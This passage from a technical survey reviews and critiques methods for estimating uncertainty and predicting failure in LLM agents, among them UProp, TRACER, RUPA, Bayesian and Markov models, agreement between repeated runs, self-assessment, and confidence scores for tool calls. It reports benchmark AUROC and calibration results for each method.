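The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing an earlier decision would reduce the uncertainty about the current one. For the payment, the intrinsic part is 0 bits and the extrinsic part is 1 bit.

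Computing the extrinsic part exactly would require following every possible sequence of decisions. Ten options at each of five steps already make 100,000 sequences. UProp samples a small share of them:

1. Sample ten possible decisions for the first step.
2. Pick one at random, in proportion to its probability, and carry it out.
3. Sample ten decisions for the next step, given what has happened so far, and again carry out one of them.
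4. Continue until the agent gives a final answer.
5. Repeat the whole run ten times, and score an answer using the runs that end in it.

A five-step task needs 500 sampled decisions, and the agent carries out 50 of them. This is slow but harmless when the actions are Wikipedia searches. An airline cannot let its agent pay for ten flights to estimate its uncertainty, so for such tasks the method needs a simulator or an environment that it can reset.

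### What the UProp score measures

Duan and colleagues add up the intrinsic and extrinsic parts of all $T$ steps and treat the total as the uncertainty of the whole sequence of decisions. The chain rule for entropy contradicts this:

$$H(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},x)$$

The intrinsic parts alone add up to the uncertainty of the sequence. Adding the extrinsic parts gives $\sum_t H(y_t\mid x)$, the sum of each step's uncertainty as seen from the start, which counts shared uncertainty more than once. In the example, the only open choice is between two flights, so the sequence has 1 bit of uncertainty. The UProp total is 2 bits, and it would be 5 if three further steps named the chosen flight. The published proof equates the UProp total with the uncertainty of the sequence, which is correct only if the steps are independent, in which case the extrinsic parts are zero.

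Double counting could still produce a useful warning, because a doubtful decision that many later steps rely on may deserve more weight. But the approximation that UProp uses for the extrinsic part does not measure whether later steps rely on it. To calculate that part, UProp needs $p(y_t\mid x)$, the probability of the current decision averaged over all the earlier decisions the agent might have made. Since each run continues from only one earlier decision, $y_{t-1}^{(k)}$, UProp estimates the average as

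$$\hat p(y_t\mid x)=p(y_t\mid y_{t-1}^{(k)},x)\sum_{n=1}^{N}K_N(d_n)$$

where $d_n$ is the difference in wording between the decision taken and the $n$th sample at that step. The kernel $K_N$ is a bell-shaped function that shrinks as the difference grows. The extrinsic estimate is the average logarithm of the ratio between $p(y_t\mid y_{t-1}^{(k)},x)$ and this approximation. The probability of the current decision cancels, leaving

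$$-\log\sum_{n=1}^{N}K_N(d_n)$$

The mutual information estimate depends only on how widely the earlier samples were spread. If an agent's samples are split between two search phrases that lead to the same article, its next decision does not depend on the phrase, so the true mutual information is zero. The estimate is still as high as if the phrases led to different articles.

The scale is also wrong. When all ten earlier samples are identical, there is no uncertainty to inherit, and Duan and colleagues intend the result to be zero. Their formula gives about 7, because the kernel's values do not add up to one. For comparison, an even choice between two flights has an entropy of 0.69 in the same units.

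Finally, UProp divides the total for a run by a factor meant to make long and short runs comparable. Writing $u_t$ for the intrinsic part of a step and $e_t$ for its extrinsic part, the score of a run is

$$\frac{\sum_t(u_t+e_t)}{\sum_t(1+e_t/u_t)}$$

This is a weighted harmonic mean of the intrinsic parts, and the extrinsic parts affect only the weights. If all steps have the same intrinsic uncertainty, the extrinsic parts cancel. Suppose the choice of flight has an intrinsic uncertainty of 1 and the payment 0.5. The score is 0.75 if the payment inherits no uncertainty, and 0.56 if it inherits 3. More inherited uncertainty lowers the score here, even though the method was designed for this situation.

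The derivation also assumes that the agent's decisions fully determine what it observes. This assumption suits a fixed database, but a customer can answer the same question in different ways. Each run follows only one of the possible answers, so UProp can miss the uncertainty from the others.

UProp's score can still predict failure, and in the reported tests it did so slightly better than its rivals. On 144 Linux tasks from AgentBench, its AUROC averaged 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for the best baseline and 0.679 for the worst. On StrategyQA it averaged 0.628, compared with 0.593 and 0.518. The reported gains of 2.3% to 11% are these differences in percentage points. The gain over the best baseline, the average token-based entropy of the steps, was 2.3 points on AgentBench and 3.5 on StrategyQA.

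Removing the extrinsic part lowered UProp's AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points. According to the formula, the remaining part should be nearly the same as the entropy baseline, but it did worse than that baseline for four of the five models. Some other difference between the two calculations must therefore affect the results, and the ablation probably overstates the extrinsic part's contribution.

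### The worst moments of a run

A run can fail because of one bad episode while every token looks confident. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, therefore added signals that do not come from the model's probabilities, and let the largest signal at each step set that step's risk:

$$r_t=\max\{U_t,\ \alpha D_{\text{rep}}(t),\ \beta D_{\text{tool}}(t),\ \gamma D_{\text{user}}(t)\}$$

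$D_{\text{rep}}$ is high when the agent repeats one of its recent messages in both meaning and wording. $D_{\text{tool}}$ measures how little a tool's output resembles the call that produced it, and $D_{\text{user}}$ measures how little the customer's reply resembles the agent's message. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are adjustable. $U_t$ is again the average negative log-probability per token, but it now excludes function words, highly predictable tokens and numbers. Excluding numbers is a drawback for an airline, where a wrong date or fare is among the most likely errors.

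The trajectory score combines the highest step risk with the average risk over a chosen fraction of the riskiest steps. Suppose the agent in the opening example repeats an old query while searching fares, with a weighted repetition signal of 0.9. The step's risk is then 0.9, even though the agent's own uncertainty there is 0.05. If the riskiest two of the five steps count and both parts of the score have equal weight, the trajectory score is 0.78, while the mean uncertainty is still 0.12. Because it takes a maximum, TRACER avoids SAUP's problem with confident errors if the error leaves a visible trace. Opening the wrong booking may leave none, since the call and the returned record match.

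Tayebati and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the chance of a breakdown. The bound assumes that the hazard at each step is at most a constant times the risk score $r_t$, which means that the score is never low at a dangerous step. The experiments have to test this assumption.

The evaluation used τ²-bench with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini in the airline, retail and telecom domains. TRACER had the highest AUROC in all nine model-domain combinations, ranging from 0.673 to 0.809. The headline gain of 37.1% is the relative increase from 0.541 to 0.742 for GPT-4.1 mini on the 50 airline tasks. SAUP ranged from 0.428 to 0.673 on the same runs, so its advantage on question answering did not carry over to customer service.

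Most of the improvement seems to come from the new signals. Summing the signals at each step instead of taking their maximum lowered AUROC by 0.4 to 3 points, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the airline domain, where it lowered AUROC by 10.5 points. This comparison covers only how signals are combined within a step, so it does not show whether emphasising the worst steps of a run is better than averaging over all of them.

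For Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER crossed its alarm threshold within the first fifth of the run in 97% of failed retail and telecom tasks and 68% of failed airline tasks. These figures exclude successful runs. An alarm that went off at the first step of every run would score 100%, so the result means little without a false alarm rate.

### Links between distant steps

An error in looking up a booking may have little effect on the next search but ruin the payment several steps later. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as a graph whose nodes are requests, actions and observations. Its method, RUPA, relates each new action to earlier nodes in seven ways. Six link the action to the immediately preceding step, the latest instruction or observation, a similar earlier action, a line of reasoning the agent is continuing, an alternative it is trying, and an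 observation that reports an error. The seventh compares the action with the original goal.

RUPA then averages the uncertainty stored at the linked nodes, giving stronger and more recent links more weight. Take a payment linked to the choice of flight just before it, with an uncertainty of 0.2, and to a failed fare search one step earlier, with an uncertainty of 0.8. The default strengths are 0.35 for a link to the preceding step and 0.85 for a link to an error, and each additional step of distance multiplies a link by 0.8. Setting the method's other factors aside, the payment inherits

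$$\frac{0.35\times0.2+0.68\times0.8}{0.35+0.68}\approx0.60$$

A rule that used only the preceding step would carry forward 0.2. RUPA mixes the inherited value with a running average of earlier scores, adds the current step's uncertainty, and stores the result for later steps to inherit.

RUPA finds links between steps through text similarity and cue words such as "therefore", "instead" and "error", within a window of five steps by default. These links do not trace where information actually went. For example, RUPA has no rule that connects a payment to the lookup that supplied its reservation number. Ma and colleagues set the link strengths by hand, and a further adjustment for each kind of relation comes from unlabelled trajectories.

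Ma and colleagues compared all four methods on the same trajectories. They used the released code for TRACER but had to reimplement SAUP and UProp from their descriptions. The table gives AUROC averaged over τ²-bench, GAIA and Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

| Model | Token entropy | SAUP | UProp | TRACER | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.608 | 0.656 |
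| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.743 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.823 | 0.861 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.525 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.694 | 0.718 |

RUPA has the highest average for every model, 1.0 to 4.8 points above the next-best method, but it does not lead on every individual test. For gpt-oss-120B on τ²-bench, UProp reached 0.716 and RUPA 0.577. The choice of model matters far more than the choice of method. Plain token entropy on Gemma 4 31B scores higher than RUPA does on any model outside the Gemma family. SAUP, UProp and TRACER have no consistent ranking.

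The graph seems to help. For MiniMax-M2.7, AUROC fell from 0.718 to 0.681 when random links replaced the real ones, about as low as with no graph (0.678). The scores also helped the agent choose actions. When Qwen3.5-27B sampled several actions at each step and took the one with the lowest RUPA score, its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was 21.3%, compared with 10.5% for a random choice and 15.0% with SAUP.

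RUPA's score may partly measure the length of a run. It adds each step's uncertainty to an average of earlier scores, so it tends to rise during a run even if every step is equally uncertain. None of the papers on SAUP, UProp, TRACER and RUPA uses the number of steps as a baseline, so it is unclear how close a step count alone would come to their AUROCs.

### Finding the faulty stage

The scores described so far can rank trajectories but are not probabilities. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain events and their dependencies, to estimate both the chance of failure and the stage responsible. The paper's system answers questions by searching Wikipedia. A planner decides what to look for, an evaluator judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and a generator writes the answer.

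For the planner and evaluator, the uncertainty signal is how much resampled outputs differ in meaning from the chosen one. The generator's confidence is the probability it assigns to "yes" or "true" when asked whether its answer is correct. The network counts the system as working only if all three stages work. If the stages enter as independent probabilities, this is the product rule again, so confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give about a 50% chance that the answer is right.

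Given a failure, the network can also work backwards. The chance that a stage was faulty is its own error probability divided by the chance that anything failed:

| Stage | Confidence | Chance that it was faulty, given a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.496 = 20% |
| Evaluator | 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.496 = 40% |
| Generator | 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.496 = 60% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because several stages can fail together. Under these assumptions, the network always ranks the stages by their original uncertainty, so it cannot identify a faulty stage that had low uncertainty. To do that, it would have to model how a bad plan changes the evidence or the answer.

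Donaldson and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano, on 200 questions from each of two datasets. On HotpotQA, the network's AUROC was 0.716 and 0.724, slightly above the 0.699 and 0.715 of the generator's own signal. On StrategyQA, the planner and evaluator signals did worse than guessing and lowered the network's AUROC below the generator's. The network's ECE was 0.11 to 0.14 on HotpotQA but 0.48 to 0.49 on StrategyQA, where it greatly overestimated the chance of failure. Calibration may have been better on HotpotQA in large part because the models failed more often there, which made pessimistic forecasts more accurate.

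All these tests compare a stage's signal with the correctness of the final answer, so they cannot show that the network identifies the faulty stage. Testing that requires runs in which the faulty stage is known. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) describes a benchmark that creates such runs by introducing specific faults into question-answering runs, for instance by removing the retrieved evidence. A method must then identify both the kind of stage that failed and the search round in which it failed.

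### Success as a destination

A Markov chain offers a way to calculate the chance of success that allows for errors and recovery. It sorts the steps of past trajectories into a few states and counts how often the agent moves from each state to every other. Success and failure are absorbing states, meaning that the run ends there. Suppose an airline's records give these probabilities for the next step:

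| Current state | Working | Handling an error | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Handling an error | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

Let $a$ be the chance of eventual success for an agent that is working normally, and $b$ the chance for one that is handling an error. Each equals the chance of immediate success plus the chances from wherever the agent goes next:

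$$a=0.15+0.60a+0.20b,\qquad b=0.50a+0.30b$$

The solution is $a\approx0.58$ and $b\approx0.42$, so an error lowers the forecast by 17 percentage points. If no agent ever recovered from an error, $a$ would be 0.375.

For any number of states, the same calculation is $(I-Q)^{-1}r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and $r$ holds the probabilities of moving directly from each unfinished state to success. The chain also gives the probability of success within a set number of steps. In this example, an agent that starts in the working state succeeds within five steps with probability 0.41 and within ten with probability 0.53.

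These forecasts assume that the next state depends only on the current one. The chain therefore gives the same forecast for an agent searching fares for the wrong booking as for one searching for the right booking, unless its states distinguish the two. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds two checks. The first compares predicted and observed times to success, and the second tests whether the previous state helps predict the next one once the current state is known. In 15 simulated datasets where the previous state did help, the first check flagged none and the second flagged all 15.

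A single chain also describes only the average task. When tasks differ in difficulty, two attempts at the same task both succeed more often than the square of the average success rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes treating this gap as a sign that one chain does not fit all tasks.

The fitted chains predicted success by a given step to within 5.3 percentage points on held-out data for seven kinds of agent. Those data were simulated from a known process, so the result tests whether the method can recover a pattern of the expected kind. The paper leaves raw trajectories from τ-bench and from SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, to future work.

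## Judging the whole trajectory: repeated runs, self-assessment and trained predictors

A method can score a finished run as a whole instead of building a score step by step. It can run the task again and check whether the runs agree, show the model its own transcript and ask whether it succeeded, or train a predictor on past runs with known outcomes. Researchers have mostly tested these approaches on complete runs. The approaches can therefore help an airline decide whether to trust a rebooking, but usually only after the agent has paid for it.

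### Agreement between repeated runs

An agent that handles the same request differently each time probably doesn't know how to handle it. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, measured this in several ways, the simplest of which compares the kinds of action in each run. For two sets $A$ and $B$, the Jaccard similarity is the number of elements they share divided by the number that appear in either:

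$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose an agent looks up a booking, searches fares, messages the customer and changes the booking. In a repeat run, it takes the same first three steps but then cancels the booking and makes a new one. Three of the six kinds of action appear in both runs, so their similarity is 0.5. If two more repeats have similarities of 0.8 and 1 to the original run, the original's score is the average of the three, 0.77.

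This score doesn't depend on the order, repetition or arguments of the tool calls. A repeated run that books Sunday instead of Saturday therefore has a similarity of 1. A run that cancels and rebooks gets a lower score, even if the customer ends up on the same flight.

Outcome agreement avoids both problems. A second model compares two transcripts and classifies whether they lead to the same result, even by different routes. The score is the share of repeat runs that match the original. Bouchard and Chauhan used a small Gemini model as the judge and checked its labels against the databases of the airline and retail tasks. Of the pairs it labelled equivalent, 88% were, and it identified 93% of all equivalent pairs.

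An agent can make the same mistake every time, so agreement between runs does not show that they are correct. Across the τ²-bench tasks, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 22% where one succeeded, and 40% where both failed. An agent that usually fails can therefore look more consistent on tasks it never solves than on those it sometimes solves. For GPT-4o mini in the telecom domain, where only 11% of runs succeeded, outcome agreement had an AUROC of 0.34, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

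### Asking the model about its own run

In P(True), the model judges a whole transcript the way the generator in Donaldson and colleagues' work judged its own answer. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether the task succeeded. This requires access to token probabilities for only that one word.

For verbalized confidence, the model writes "yes" or "no" and the probability that this guess is right. A "no" with a probability of 0.7 becomes a 0.3 chance of success.

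Bouchard and Chauhan also gave the model the rules and tool descriptions the agent had used. They ended the transcript after the agent's last action so that a customer's closing "thanks, that's right" could not reveal the answer.

### Five models on four sets of tasks

Bouchard and Chauhan compared these methods with token probabilities on 478 tasks, 278 from the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests tool use over several turns. The agents were GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3, none among the strongest models of 2026. Each agent ran every task once with its most probable outputs and three more times with some randomness. The aim was to predict whether the first run had succeeded.

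The table gives the AUROC of the best method in each family, averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task set.

| Family | Methods compared | Extra cost per task | Mean best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | none | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | one model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement on tools and actions | 4 | three runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement of closing messages | 1 | three runs and a small language model | 0.603 |
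| Agreement on outcome | 1 | three runs and three calls to the judge | 0.686 |

These averages overstate the performance of the larger families, because they use whichever method turned out best for each model and task set, a choice nobody can make in advance. Token probabilities benefit most, because they have three ways of scoring a turn and four ways of merging the scores across turns (the first, the last, the mean or the minimum).

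The merging rule strongly affects AUROC. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the same underlying score gave an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone. For GPT-4o mini, the minimum of the average token probabilities gave 0.72 on retail and 0.24 on telecom. A company that used this minimum to send its least confident telecom runs to a clerk would keep a worse set of runs than if it had chosen at random which runs to send.

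Of the 240 AUROCs for token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5. Many of these may be noise, since only 21 had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5, but 15 of those 21 were in telecom. An AUROC of 0.24 is still informative, because reversing the ranking would give 0.76. But the operator needs labelled runs from the same model and domain to know that the ranking should be reversed.

Weighting the steps did not improve on simple merging rules. The best of five scores that Bouchard and Chauhan modelled on SAUP averaged 0.434 on τ²-bench, compared with 0.53 for the best simple rule. They do not present this as a test of SAUP itself, because their records lacked the separate reasoning text and hand-labelled steps that SAUP needs. The unweighted version scored 0.426, so the low scores seem to come more from the token probabilities than from the weights.

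### A simple count of turns

An appendix to the study also reports how well run length predicts success, with shorter runs ranked as more likely to succeed. The next table compares this baseline with one fixed method from each of the main families, averaged over the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain.

| Method | Mean AUROC on τ²-bench |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities, best fixed rule | 0.53 |
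| P(True) | 0.59 |
| Agreement on the set of tools | 0.64 |
| Number of turns | 0.66 |
| Agreement on outcome | 0.68 |

Counting turns takes no extra computation, yet it did better than P(True) and about as well as running each task three more times. On the airline tasks it averaged 0.71, slightly above outcome agreement at 0.69. It does well partly because τ²-bench counts a run that reaches the step limit as a failure. It is no more dependable than the other methods, with values from 0.40 to 0.83. Bouchard and Chauhan did not combine it with the uncertainty scores, so their results do not show how much those scores add once run length is known.

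Small differences in either table mean little, because the 95% intervals around an AUROC are typically ±0.10, and ±0.17 where a model had fewer than 20 successes or failures. On the 50 airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clearly above zero only for Qwen3.5-9B (0.87 against 0.43).

How well self-assessment worked depended heavily on the task. P(True) had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL, but 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. Better agents were not reliably better at judging their own success. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but P(True) had an AUROC of 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3.

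As with UProp, an airline could repeat runs only in a simulator or a system that it can reset. Bouchard and Chauhan tried a safer version on the airline tasks with GPT-4o mini. They resampled only the next action at each point in the original run and executed none of the samples. The best AUROC for this version was 0.588, compared with 0.647 for full repeats, but there were only 12 successes, too few to tell which is better.

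The earlier τ²-bench analysis by Oh and colleagues found similar weaknesses in larger models. For GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks, verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 and average token probability had an AUROC of 0.62, and both correlated significantly with success. On retail tasks, no signal correlated significantly with success for either GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.5. Kimi-K2.5's telecom results are weak evidence either way, because it completed 96.5% of the 114 tasks and failed only about four.

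Oh and colleagues also plotted the average uncertainty over the course of a run. The curves for successful and failed runs were hard to tell apart, and in telecom the failed runs became more confident towards the end. Averaging over turns does not show whether uncertainty fell because a customer's answer resolved it or because the agent grew confident about a plan that will fail, and both can happen.

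### Training a predictor on past runs

The trained predictor in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* is called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). The 48 numbers that it computes from a run's token probabilities fall into four groups:

- **Dynamics (19):** how confidence changes between steps and between tokens, including the largest rise and the largest fall.
- **Position (14):** the level and spread of confidence in the first and last steps.
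- **Stability (10):** how much confidence varies within steps, and whether that variation is itself steady.
- **Structure (5):** the number of steps and how many tokens they contain.

The five steps of the rebooking in the previous section had confidences of 0.90, 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.98. Confidence rises by 0.08 from the first step to the last, which looks reassuring, but it falls by 0.35 at the choice of flight, the largest drop between steps. The predictor takes both numbers as inputs and learns from past runs how much weight to give each.

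The predictor is a logistic regression:

$$C=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)}}$$

where $x$ holds the 48 numbers, $w$ their weights and $b$ an offset. Most of the datasets provide only 500 runs, so a model with 48 free weights could easily fit noise. Training therefore penalises large weights. One version penalises their squares and keeps all 48 numbers. The other penalises their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

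The table shows results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions hard even for experts. The agents could search the web and run code. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

| Method | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | Last Exam: ECE | Last Exam: Brier | Last Exam: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
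| Token probabilities, last step | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.561 | 0.604 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| HTC, all 48 numbers | 0.124 | 0.704 | 0.072 | 0.098 | 0.617 |
| HTC, selected numbers | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| Always 10%, if 10% of runs succeed | – | – | 0 | 0.090 | 0.500 |

On GPQA, HTC improved both calibration and ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. HTC had learned to assign low confidence on this benchmark, where the agent nearly always fails, but it had learned little about which attempts succeed.

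### Why a low success rate makes a low ECE easy

A Brier score of 0.090 is what a constant forecast of 10% gets when 10% of runs succeed. HTC's forecasts were well calibrated but separated successes from failures only weakly, so the real success rate must have been close to 10%.

When only 10% of runs succeed, a predictor can easily get a low ECE. Always predicting 0% gives an ECE of only 0.10, compared with 0.50 if half the runs succeeded. Calibrated predictions must also average 10%, so most must be low, which leaves little room for large gaps between predicted and observed success rates. Chance also adds less error. In a group of 50 runs, the observed success rate typically differs from the true rate by about 4 percentage points if the true rate is 10%, and by about 7 if it is 50%.

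The same low success rate makes the untrained methods look very poorly calibrated. An agent that is always 80% confident has an ECE of 0.70 when 10% of runs succeed, but 0.30 when half do.

Temperature scaling is also a weak baseline here. It divides the log-odds of every confidence by the same number, which can lower 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it. If a tenth of the runs succeed and every confidence starts above 0.5, the ECE cannot fall below 0.4, and the measured ECE was 0.436. HTC has an offset that can lower all the confidences together. A fairer comparison would have given the simple methods an offset too, like the curve that cut the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.01 without improving its ranking.

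Results on a new dataset support this reading. When HTC was trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions that the agent usually answered correctly, its ECE on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.46 to 0.50. Its AUROC was 0.62 to 0.65, the same as when it was trained on Humanity's Last Exam. HTC therefore ranked runs equally well after training on either dataset, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on the new one because they depend on how often the agent succeeds.

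### Transfer to GAIA and the quality of the labels

A more ambitious test trained one predictor on seven datasets and applied it to the 165 questions of GAIA, which were not in the training data. The result depends on the measure:

| Predictor on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on seven other datasets | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
| Trained on GAIA | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

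The paper emphasises that the general predictor had the lowest ECE, but the predictor trained on GAIA was better on the other two measures. A constant forecast of 50% always has a Brier score of 0.25, so the general predictor's 0.245 is barely better than a forecast made with no information.

Pooling datasets can also make the ranking look better than it is. On 3,446 pooled runs from the seven training datasets, HTC's AUROC was 0.843, higher than on any one of the eight datasets alone. In a pooled test, giving higher scores to runs from easy datasets raises a predictor's AUROC, even if the scores don't separate successes from failures within each dataset. The five structure numbers alone, which describe only steps and token counts, reached 0.783.

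The correctness labels are also imperfect, because they came from a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases they checked. That accuracy may be adequate when half the runs succeed, but the errors matter more when few do. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are correct and the model mislabels 5% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. It would mark about 70 answers as correct, of which about 22 would be wrong. A predictor can therefore have an ECE of only 0.031 against these labels and still misstate the true success rate by more than that.

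### Forecasts before, during and after the task

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* proves that the expected Brier score of the best possible forecast never gets worse as a run goes on and more information becomes available. Agents' forecasts of their own success do not reliably follow this pattern.

Kaddour and colleagues collected forecasts at several points in 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent made the forecasts, using the same model as the agent doing the repair. Before the repair, the forecasting agent could read the code but not change or run it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, either with a neutral prompt or with instructions to look for bugs first.

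| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

For all three models, the forecast made before any work ranked the tasks slightly better than the review of the finished change, though none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know an exact setting in the Chromium browser engine. The reviewer gave 82% after seeing a tidy change, but the change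 failed.

The forecasts fell during the repair. Claude's averaged 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. They fell for both successes and failures, and the two groups' averages stayed within five percentage points of each other. By the halfway point, Claude's AUROC had fallen from 0.62 to 0.52. Its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19 over the same period, but only because the average forecast was passing closer to the true success rate as it fell.

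Having the models look for bugs before forecasting lowered every model's forecasts and ECE. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell equally for successful and failed repairs, so recalibration could have achieved the same improvement. Claude's forecasts fell by 16 points on failed repairs and 8 on successful ones, which suggests that the search found real problems, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The bug search cost about twice as much as an ordinary review.

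In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents working on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified to forecast their own chance of success after every tool call. Only four of ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better at the end than after the first step, and models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas the forecasts for Claude Opus 4.5 fell in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The prompts may explain this difference, since Kaddour and colleagues told their separate forecaster to look for signs of confusion.

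In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. The model had an even chance of being able to do each job, and it saw the result of every job it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began turning down more work, and by the fifth job it accepted about half. Its profits rose even though it got no better at ranking the jobs by its chance of success. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every job and made almost no profit. All the models chose sensibly given their own forecasts, so the losses came from overestimating their chances of success.

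Later evidence from household and other physical tasks is more favourable to judging a run after it ends. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026), all eight models judged the outcome more accurately after the run than before it. But their confidence rose along with their accuracy, and the ECE after the run was still between 0.09 and 0.35. Judging progress also became harder as a task went on. Early in a task, almost nothing has been completed, so a model that reports no progress is usually right. Later, it has to check which actions worked and whether earlier results still hold.

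## Confidence in choosing a tool and filling in its arguments

A score for a whole run usually arrives after the agent has paid. A score for a single tool call can be ready before the call runs, while the application can still block it. Every call involves three decisions: whether to use a tool at all, which tool to use, and what values to give its arguments. The chance that the call is right is

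$$P(\text{should call})\times P(\text{right tool}\mid\text{should call})\times P(\text{right arguments}\mid\text{right tool})$$

Suppose the airline's agent is about to search fares with confidences of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.50, where the 0.50 is for the date because "the weekend" could mean either day. The product is 0.48, and it would be the same if the 0.50 were for the decision to call a tool. But doubt about the date is a reason to ask the customer, while doubt about whether any tool fits is a reason to answer directly or decline. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* therefore has the agent output several uncertainty signals with each action instead of one.

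The thresholds differ because some errors do more harm than others. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold from the size of that harm. If a right call is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0 and a wrong call loses $L$, the agent should run a call when its chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$. A fare search on the wrong day wastes a second, so $L$ might be 1/9 and the threshold 0.1. A payment for the wrong day might have an $L$ of 9 and a threshold of 0.9. The harm also varies between decisions within a call. Wrongly declining a request fails the whole task, but a needless question about the date takes the customer only a few seconds, so the agent should need less doubt to ask than to decline.

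### Reading confidence from a structured call

Most tokens in a tool call are brackets, quotation marks and argument names, which the model rarely gets wrong. Suppose a call to search for fares has 30 tokens, six of which belong to argument values. One of those six, the day in the date, has a probability of 0.5, and the other 29 tokens in the call each have a probability of 0.99.

| Score | Value |
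|---|---|
| Geometric mean of all 30 tokens | 0.97 |
| Product of all 30 tokens | 0.37 |
| Product of the six value tokens | 0.48 |
| Lowest single token | 0.50 |

The geometric mean would pass a threshold of 0.9 even though the date is as likely to be wrong as right, and more punctuation would push it closer to 1. The full product is too low because the 29 routine tokens reduce it by a quarter. Part of that reduction comes from probability assigned to alternatives, such as different spacing or argument order, that would have produced the same search.

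*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores on single-turn BFCL tasks, using eight open-weight models with at most 12 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting whether a call was correct. Semantic entropy measures disagreement among ten sampled calls, and here two calls counted as the same only if their text was identical.

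| Requests | Product | Average | Least likely token | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function on offer, one call needed | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Four kinds of task combined | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| The same, plus requests that no function can serve | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Averaging hardly affects the ranking when every request needs a single call. It does worse when some requests need several calls, probably because longer outputs have more places for errors and an average hides this. Drawing ten samples gave no advantage over the product, which needs only one sample.

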